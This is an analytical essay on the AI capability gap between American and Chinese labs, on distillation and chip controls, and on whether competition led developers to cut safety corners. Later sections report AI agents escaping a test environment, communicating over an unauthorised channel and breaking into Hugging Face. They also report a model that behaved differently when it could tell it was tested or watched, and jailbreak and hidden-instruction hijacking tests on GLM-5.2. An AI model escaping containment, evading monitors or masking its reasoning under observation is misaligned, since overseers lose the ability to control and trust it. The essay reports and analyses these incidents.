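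Estimates that agree aren't always independent. 80,000 Hours and Heffernan both put China six and a half months behind, and *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts it six to seven months behind. Heffernan cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. ChinaTalk relies on Epoch AI's average and on the same think tank, whose analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The three figures are closer to one measurement repeated than to three separate ones. The British and American government tests, and Ihle's, provide more independent support.

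### Is the gap now widening?

The gap looked small in the summer of 2026 partly because of timing. Kimi K3 came out about seven weeks before Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which scaling01 suspected were already finished.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months if American labs stop Chinese labs from training on their models' outputs. The projection starts from an estimate by Mozilla, which put open-weight models three to six months behind in September.

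The article also attributes to Epoch AI a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The Epoch AI finding that seems to fit best covers only cyber security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI built from cyber security tests, and finds that GLM-5.3 scores where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. This can't be the gap to Opus 5.5, which came out in September, a month after GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's autumn figure for cyber security is at the top of the range that UK AISI measured in the summer, which hints at a wider gap but doesn't prove one, since the two used different tests.

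Current scores on the Artificial Analysis index are stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware gives the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 points and Fable 5.2 65. GPT-6 Astra has 57, so China's best model in late November was ten points behind an American model that was almost three months old. In July, Kimi K3 had been less than two months behind on this index. Some of the change is due to Artificial Analysis altering its tests, because Chinese models do worse on some of the new ones, such as a measure of how often a model invents facts. In August, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gave that model 60 points, more than any Chinese model has on the current version. GLM-5.3 hasn't become less capable since then, so only scores from the same version of the index are comparable.

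A rough calculation using ECI scores also suggests that Moonshot would need a long time to catch up. If it kept improving at its July rate, it would have reached about 160 points by 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at 174. Gaining another 14 points at that rate would take about a year, or nearly ten months if the revision that added three points to GPT-6 Astra's score also raised Moonshot's. Both figures are extrapolations, because Moonshot's newer model may be better or worse than its trend, and Fable 5.2 is a single large jump.

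ChinaTalk reaches a similar estimate by a different method. It adds two months to the published estimates of six or seven, to allow for the models that American labs hold back. The total of eight or nine months describes how large the gap has been all along, so it doesn't imply that the gap has grown. The two months are the author's personal judgement, which outsiders can't check.

As of early December 2026, the evidence suggests that released Chinese models are six to eight months behind released American ones, measured by when American models reached the same level. Chinese models will probably take longer than that to reach the current American level. The gap has most likely widened since July, though no single index has measured it the same way in both months.

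### The domestic and national gaps side by side

The table compares the distance between American labs with the distance to China. In each row the gap is from the leading American lab:

| Measure | To the second American lab | To the fifth American lab | To the best Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points, 1 September 2026 | 0.8 (OpenAI) | 7.3 (Meta) | About 6 (Moonshot) |
| The same in months, at 14 points a year | 0.7 | 6.3 | About 5 |
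| Months by release dates, when the follower's model came out | None | 5.9–7.8 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Months for a rival to match a new record | Just over 3 (median since September 2024, any American rival) | – | 6.6–12.5 (forecast for Mythos Preview) |
| Artificial Analysis points, late November 2026 | 3 (OpenAI) | – | 18 (Moonshot) |

The race between American labs is closer than the race with China on every measure. In ECI points, the gap to China is seven or eight times the gap between the top two American labs. In time to match a record, it is only about three times as large, because even close American rivals take a few months to match each other's records. The time comparison is more relevant to how long a leader could pause before somebody overtook it.

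The two races also overlap in the middle of the rankings, where some American companies are as close to Chinese competitors as to each other. In September, xAI and Meta were level with the Chinese company Moonshot on the ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 passed Google's best model in June, according to Hindustan Times, and two Chinese companies were still ahead of Google in early September.

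Google has since pulled ahead of the Chinese labs. Tom's Hardware lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as clearly ahead of every Chinese lab in late November, and doesn't include xAI. The rival close enough to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI next month is American, but xAI's may well be Moonshot, a Chinese lab. A rule that slowed only American companies would make xAI lose its place in the rankings long before the United States lost the lead.

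## Why do leads last weeks between American labs and months over China?

A lead lasts as long as the follower lacks something it can't quickly buy, hire or copy. The leading American labs draw on the same chip makers, investors and researchers, so an advantage in any of these rarely stays with one lab for long. Chinese labs can copy much of what American labs do, but they can't get nearly as many good chips.

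### Rivals with the same means

Investors favour whichever American lab is ahead, but they still fund the others. Even the $20 billion that OpenAI was struggling to raise in December is more than DeepSeek raised in its record round.

The labs' suppliers overlap too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google and Meta are also in the race, and OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing power from companies in this group.

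Among labs that all have a great deal of compute, though, knowing how to use it seems to matter more than having the most. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has the largest AI data centre in the world, but xAI was still months behind in September. Its Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Knowledge of new methods spreads quickly. Researchers take it with them when rivals hire them, and labs can often work out a method from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A release also shows rivals that an approach works. After OpenAI released o1, its first full reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

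Copying still takes time. Epoch AI supposes that a lab which learned a rival's method on the day of release would need about three months to train a model with it, plus time to get the method working. This fits the four to five months that Google and Anthropic took to match o1-mini. But OpenAI overtook Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days, so it must already have been well into developing GPT-5.2. The shortest leads therefore come from rivals working on similar models and finishing at slightly different times.

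Labs can also respond to a rival without training a new model from scratch. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that much progress now comes after a model is released, from further training or from giving it more time to reason.

### From chips to months

The Institute for Progress, the American think tank, has estimated how long a lead the country's advantage in chips should produce. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both rely on the estimate, which has three steps:

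1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this should put China about 13 months behind.
3. Adversarial distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the American labs' joint industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from the adversarial kind, in which a competitor copies a model against its owner's terms.

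Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Distillation's 6.5 months equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

At 3.25 months per doubling, a year is worth a factor of about 13. So the estimate implies that a lab's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the improvement in its methods) grows about 13-fold a year. Four times the chips and methods three times as efficient would come close to that. In general,

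lead in months = 12 × log(compute advantage) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute).

The table shows how much the answer depends on both inputs:

| Compute advantage | Lead if effective compute grows 5-fold a year | 13-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.2 months | 3.3 months | 2.0 months |
| 5 times | 12.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| 10 times | 17.2 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| 16 times | 20.7 | 13.0 | 8.1 |
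| 50 times | 29.2 | 18.3 | 11.5 |

At the middle rate, an American lab with twice its rival's compute would lead by about three months, roughly as long as American records have stood. xAI's case suggests that the formula is unreliable for any single lab.

### Where the estimate is weak

The compute ratio depends on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a ratio of five and notes that many companies and other users share the chips in both countries. With a ratio of five, the middle column gives a lead of 7.5 months, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to distillation. The ratio of 16 compares top labs, so it is more relevant to a race between them, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

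A country short of chips can also concentrate them on one model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any individual training run. A Chinese lab may have enough chips to train one competitive model but too few to run many experiments or serve many customers.

The lead in months is less certain than the ratio of compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls once some model has reached it. The compute needed falls by a factor of 60 a year under one way of averaging the data and 16 under another, and the author expects about 20 over the next year. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth 11 months. This leaves out growth in the follower's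 own stock of chips, which would shorten the lead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a lower, less precise rate of several times a year, possibly ten or more.

Distillation may also be counted twice. Some of the followers whose progress sets these rates presumably trained on leaders' outputs, so the conversion may already include part of the benefit.

The distillation step looks weakest because it relies on little evidence, chiefly DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train much smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI found that this reduced the compute needed severalfold on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, but a hundredfold or more on MATH, a mathematics test. Under the Institute for Progress's conversion, a fourfold saving equals 6.5 months and a hundredfold saving nearly 22, which is more than the whole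 lead, so the result depends on how one averages over subjects. DeepSeek was also distilling its own model, with full access to its reasoning and no one trying to prevent it.

The estimate leaves China 6.5 months behind, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. But several combinations of compute ratio, growth rate and distillation would fit seven months equally well. ChinaTalk adds two months to the gap for unreleased American models and suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from following. Together, these adjustments would put an unaided China more than 15 months behind, which is inconsistent with the 13 months predicted from the compute ratio.

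Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, gives a similar estimate in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article puts the gap at three to six months, and Khan thinks it could almost double without distillation. His estimate is not entirely independent, since he co-wrote an August report for the Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The report asks the government to close gaps in chip controls and help companies resist distillation, and estimates that make chips and distillation look decisive support both requests.

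### Can copying make up for missing chips?

Epoch AI starts from the rougher assumption that a typical Chinese lab has a tenth of the compute of a leading American lab. A clever technique closes that gap only if it helps the Chinese lab more than the American one. If both become twice as efficient, the American lab still has ten times as much effective compute.

Poorer labs probably don't have an advantage in inventing better methods. Testing ideas takes compute, and some innovations help more at larger scale, though scarcity pushes poorer labs to be efficient. American labs can also outbid Chinese labs for researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

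Copying methods helps more, but American labs can also copy Chinese methods, especially when Chinese labs publish them. Chinese labs also still have to find out what works through their own experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

Distillation helps followers more than the leader, because the leader has no better model to learn from. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now put more than half their computing resources into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the results without repeating all the failed attempts. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Smaller models absorb less of a teacher model's abilities, distilled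 models may be good mainly at the tasks in their training data, and the follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many subjects.

Others think this account gives Chinese labs too little credit. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a stronger model's output is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing access to that output would slow progress much. Kyle Chan testified to a congressional committee that distillation can improve a model only so far.

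The case for Chinese talent is strong. Hindustan Times reports that more than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, based on papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, and 80,000 Hours says that more of those educated in China are staying there to work. DeepSeek invented widely admired ways to save memory and training effort. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to store its parameters in only four bits each, which makes it much cheaper to run. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that necessity has made such efficiency more central to research in China than in the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) finds that open publication also lets Chinese labs build on each other's work faster.

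These achievements don't explain the missing months very well, because American labs can read the same papers and run the same open models. But distillation could be worth half a year without being the main driver of progress. In the Institute for Progress's calculation, it moves China forward by a fixed amount, as a one-off purchase of chips would. A lab that could no longer distill would fall back by up to 6.5 months, then keep improving through its own work. The sceptics would be wrong only if they claimed that this setback was negligible.

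How far a lab would fall behind also depends on its other sources of data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs copy because they are desperate for good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from their parent's other products. ByteDance fits this argument, since its founder has banned its AI lab from distilling other companies' models. Alibaba does not fit, because it has one of the largest internet businesses in China, yet Anthropic has accused it of the biggest distillation campaign so far.

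### Distillation campaigns and defences in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the distillation involved about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, and cited similar disclosures by OpenAI and Google. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of those exchanges, mainly to train its models to program with little supervision. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba had collected 151 million of them.

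Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese labs deny owing their progress to distillation. A count of messages also doesn't measure what a lab learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the real effect of the February cases to be very mixed. It describes most distillation as fairly benign, with labs using a strong model to clean up data they already have.

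Documents from China show that the practice is widespread, though mostly at a more modest level. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other records in which Chinese firms and universities use American models' answers to train smaller domestic ones. In July, American officials complained to Chinese regulators that some of this might be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and made no firm commitments.

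American labs have since tightened their defences. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automated detectors to look for extraction. In OpenAI's own tests, attackers' success rate at recovering the hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation. It says early evidence shows distillers collecting 90 to 99% less data. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year at October's sales rate.

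A 90% cut may be less decisive than it sounds, because it would still leave 18 million of the 180 million messages in Anthropic's September report, more than the total disclosed in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples from its best model to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, although matching a frontier model takes far more data. But the remaining messages should be less useful than before, because they no longer contain the reasoning.

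Programming is the hardest skill to protect. When Claude works on a customer's software, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine, so whoever controls that machine can record every step. A Chinese lab can run the recorded code to check it, then train on whatever works. ChinaTalk also describes a grey market of resellers who provide access to Claude through foreign accounts, some of whom sell their users' conversations as training data.

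### Rented, smuggled and home-made chips

Most Chinese computing power still comes from American chips, despite the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In 2026, Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits. The largest channel is renting, according to 80,000 Hours. Under the export rules, Nvidia could not sell its best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could use the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore.

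The American government has begun to close that route. Tom's Hardware reports that in the autumn the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting to Chinese customers, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. On 16 November, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

If the new rules halved Chinese labs' compute, the American lead would grow by 3.25 months, according to the Institute for Progress's conversion. Stopping distillation completely would add twice as much. The full effect would take time to appear in released models, because labs can still finish and release what they have already trained.

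Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is unlikely to make up the shortfall soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Only about 16% of its AI chips this year contain Chinese memory. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 equals 1 to 2% of American production. Epoch AI estimates that the large data centre Huawei has built at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

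McGuire, who supports the controls, argues in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that V4's lag of about half a year is evidence that they are working. The controls have probably kept China from catching up, but V4's lag isn't longer than usual, so it doesn't show that they have pushed China further back. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the capability gap has held steady because the overall compute gap has too. If so, a real shortage of rented chips should widen the capability gap.

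### Anthropic's forecast for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, disrupts distillation, and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese labs nearly catch up. Anthropic attributes China's current position to talent, evasion of the controls, and distillation.

The low end of the forecast is modest by the Institute for Progress's reckoning, since today's sixteenfold compute advantage should already give a lead of 13 months if nobody copied. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170 times. 80,000 Hours puts the current ratio between the compute each country manufactures at about 50, so even if China had no foreign chips, the lead would be only 18 months. To reach two years, the leader would probably need another advantage, such as AI that speeds up its own research. In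 April, Epoch AI called such gains noticeable at most, but it expects them to grow.

Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends, because Chinese labs sell cheaper models to some of the same customers, partly by learning from Claude. The paper was also lobbying. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) notes that it came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. This is a reason to distrust the size of the forecast more than its direction, because the chip shortage is real.

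### How the American race helps China catch up

American labs release models to take customers from each other, and each release gives Chinese labs a better model to learn from. *The Imitation Trap*, from AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reports that Chinese equivalents arrive roughly four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic launches a model with new abilities. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that a developer can choose its questions to extract particular skills. The developer can also choose which of the American labs' competing flagship models to learn from.

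Releases also show followers what to work on. A source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. Followers save money, too, by buying later. ChinaTalk notes that American labs pay a premium for the newest training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell for far less after some months.

A lab can protect a model by not selling it to the public, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. Domestic competition makes that expensive, because customers can go to a rival whose model is nearly as good. It also weakens the protection, which can deny China little more than the lab's lead over its nearest unprotected rival. If Anthropic shut out every distiller but OpenAI didn't, Chinese labs could learn from an OpenAI model that was perhaps a month or two less advanced.

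This gives American labs a reason to cooperate on distillation even as they compete for customers. A Fudan University memo, citing a Bloomberg report from early April, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic can more easily accept losing 5 to 7% of its revenue if its rivals are turning away the same customers.

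Copying also has a drawback for China. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told his AI lab that distillation merely reproduces what Claude can already do, and that a company relying on it could keep narrowing the gap but would struggle to overtake. The Information, a technology news site, instead attributed his ban on distilling outsiders' models to fear of the White House. ByteDance also needs distillation less than most labs do, because about 380 million people use its chatbot every month and supply it with data. Moonshot and MiniMax have no such source, so they have much more to gain from distilling the next American release.

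## In which race have developers cut corners?

If Armstrong and colleagues are right, labs that are weeks apart should skimp on safety more than countries that are months apart. A case of corner-cutting supports this prediction only if a developer dropped or shortened a safety step while a rival was close, and a document or witness links the change to the rival. Without that evidence, the step may have been dropped because it was useless or because the developer was short of staff. Few of the well-known cases meet all three conditions, and they usually lack the evidence of a link.

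### Days instead of months at OpenAI

The strongest case comes from a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had drastically cut the time it spent testing new models for danger. Eight people, both employees and outside testers, said they had days for work that used to take months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while newer models sometimes got less than a week. The word "reckless" in the title comes from one of the testers. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the tests also became less thorough and got fewer resources.

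Google had taken the top ECI score on 25 March, and OpenAI took it back with o3 on 16 April, five days after the report. OpenAI had therefore tested o3 for days while it was behind. It had spent six months testing GPT-4, which had no close competitor and held the top score for almost a year. The race models predict this difference.

The evidence linking the cuts to competition is good but imperfect. TechBriefly attributes them to OpenAI's wish to keep its competitive edge, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) mentions a former OpenAI researcher's warning about an arms race. But the eight people are anonymous, and accounts differ on who the competitors were. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly singles out open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 had come out that January, only one to four months behind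 OpenAI's models. A Chinese lab may therefore have helped push an American one to test less, but as a commercial competitor, without either government's involvement.

The new testing schedule also has a more innocent explanation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a safety policy revised the same month, starts with automated tests for every new frontier model, followed by slower expert work if an internal safety committee asks for it. Automated tests save time without necessarily missing anything, and when a company releases models frequently, each one has less that is new to check. Still, this doesn't explain why a tester thought the schedule was reckless.

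### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The revised framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer builds or releases a model that has dangerous capabilities but lacks comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a model would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less.

The company must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, admit publicly that it is making the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* paraphrases it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out all the conditions.

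The conditions prevent OpenAI from being the first to lower its safeguards or having the weakest ones. They don't prevent a gradual decline, because a developer that always stays slightly safer than its least careful rival will still lower its safeguards as that rival does. The rival could also be Chinese. An open-weight model with dangerous capabilities would be an obvious trigger, since anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

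OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. When its safety committee judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from models that other companies have already released. That part of the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce anything.

The clause links safety to rivals in writing, but it only permits OpenAI to drop a safety step. The same revision ended required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, Fortune reports, but nothing connects that change to a competitor. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules covered it.

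In February 2026, when its rivals were close, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge concerned future conduct, and it is unknown whether Anthropic has since skipped a pause that the old version would have required.

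The new condition will rarely hold among American labs. Since September 2024, another American lab has typically matched each new record in a little over three months. If a significant lead means half a year without any rival coming within a point, no lab has had one since then. If only Chinese rivals counted, the leading American lab would have had one much more often.

A lab also can't easily tell whether it has such a lead. The policy took effect the day Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. That model was probably well ahead of every released model, but OpenAI's unreleased models may have been closer to it.

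Other developers have loosened their rules too. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report, cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or scrapped internal "red lines", levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. The institute warned that this puts pressure on other companies to lower their standards. All four companies are American, but that may be because they had made the most promises that could be weakened.

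Some developers publish so little that outsiders can't tell whether they have cut corners. In an earlier edition of the institute's safety index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported any testing for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism, according to Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*. A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. xAI and Meta, which reported no such testing, were also not close to the lead.

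### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing METR's investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel they weren't supposed to have and about 700 took part in the break-in. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations.

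Both companies failed to contain their models at a time when they were less than a point apart. OpenAI concluded that its safety assumptions had been too weak, and acknowledged how quickly models had improved at hacking, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. It did not list haste as a cause, but that is weak evidence against haste, because a company has little reason to volunteer that it was in a hurry.

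After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI isolated its workloads and networks more strictly, began continuous security testing, and built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI could presumably have done some of this earlier, since isolating a network is an old technique. But the new monitoring increases computing needs by about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

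The Institute for Progress's conversion of 3.25 months per doubling of compute gives a rough estimate of the delay. If the extra 20% applied to all of a lab's work, it would set the lab back by a little under a month. That is almost half of the two-month lead OpenAI probably had over Anthropic in early September, but only about an eighth of the American lead over China. The same precaution therefore uses up much more of a lab's lead in the domestic race, which gives the lab a motive to skip it, though this is not evidence that OpenAI acted on that motive.

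OpenAI's rules had also fallen behind its models. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, capabilities had got ahead of safety research. The company's 2025 framework said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest danger level. In August 2026, while still rewriting the framework, OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might already be at that level in cyber security.

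Whether OpenAI also cut its safety staff is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that prepares for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The release of Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, comes closer to meeting the test. Safety testers had found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only because of that. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it without waiting for a clear answer. 80,000 Hours blames competition, because every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. That is a plausible account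 of the incentives, but no witness has said that competition was the reason for the release.

### Restraint by labs that were almost level

The clearest examples of restraint also came from the same close race. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. According to Business Today, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there".

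OpenAI slowed down even though it was then less than one ECI point behind Anthropic. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a runner-up that close is the most tempted to cut corners.

OpenAI slowed down again when it was ahead. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and later acknowledged that this had hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. At the end of the month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship. *AI #188*, by the blogger Zvi, attributes the decision to alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its developer intended. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on safety tests.

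OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks later. Anthropic had meanwhile taken the top ECI score with Fable 5.2, but Astra matched it eight days later, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The delay therefore kept OpenAI from the top of that index for little more than a week. Its cost in sales is harder to estimate.

Other labs also held back. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported. After its own break-ins, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, ETV Bharat reported Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security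 concerns. He had a reason to publicise the delay, because he cited it while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

### Why did they hold back?

The dates rule out a shortage of computing power as the explanation for OpenAI's first pauses. A shortage would have given OpenAI less to lose by pausing training, and in September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But heavy use of Astra contributed to that shortage, and OpenAI had begun pausing work four weeks before Astra came out.

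Public anger also came mostly too late. The writer Jasmine Sun recalls in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that people had noticed the Hugging Face break-in by mid-August, but it wasn't yet a huge story. Later reports showed it was much worse than people had thought, and politicians of both parties took it up.

In August, the labs had also not yet reassured each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his call to slow frontier AI development in September, and the White House accord that gave labs the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards came at the end of that month. Both may have made later restraint easier, but they came too late to explain what OpenAI did in August.

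The break-in itself did come first, followed by evidence that Astra was even better at hacking. This is consistent with the race models, in which a greater fear of disaster lowers enmity. Suppose that two labs are 0.1 apart and that the loser forfeits half the value of winning. If a disaster would destroy only the value of winning, enmity is 0.5 and the leader's safety settles at 20%. If both labs come to believe that a disaster would also do additional harm equal to four times that value, enmity falls to 0.1 and the leader's safety rises to 100%, even though the gap between the labs is still 0.1.

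The break-in also hurt the company responsible for it, as happens in the model in *To regulate or not*. OpenAI faced embarrassment and scrutiny, while its rivals could go on selling. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra made some commercial sense too, since businesses don't want an agent that ignores its instructions. Both reasons for caution would be weaker for a danger that customers can't see and that would harm every lab equally.

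The pauses were also short compared with the leads at stake. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, much less than the three months a record typically lasts, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would give up half a year. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", but also that pacing doesn't mean stopping.

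OpenAI has since made another sacrifice, and this one is easier to verify. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that in November the company published internal figures on how its models had improved during training, and conceded that these would help competitors judge its progress.

### The safeguards on Chinese models

Some of the capable models with the weakest safeguards are Chinese. CAISI gave 30 openly malicious hacking requests to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting around safeguards. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building tools to exploit software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

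GLM-5.2 did better at resisting attempts to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in its emails or documents. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. It resisted attacks that CAISI developed by repeated trial less well than closed American models did, but better than other open-weight models. Z.ai published no results of its own for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards.

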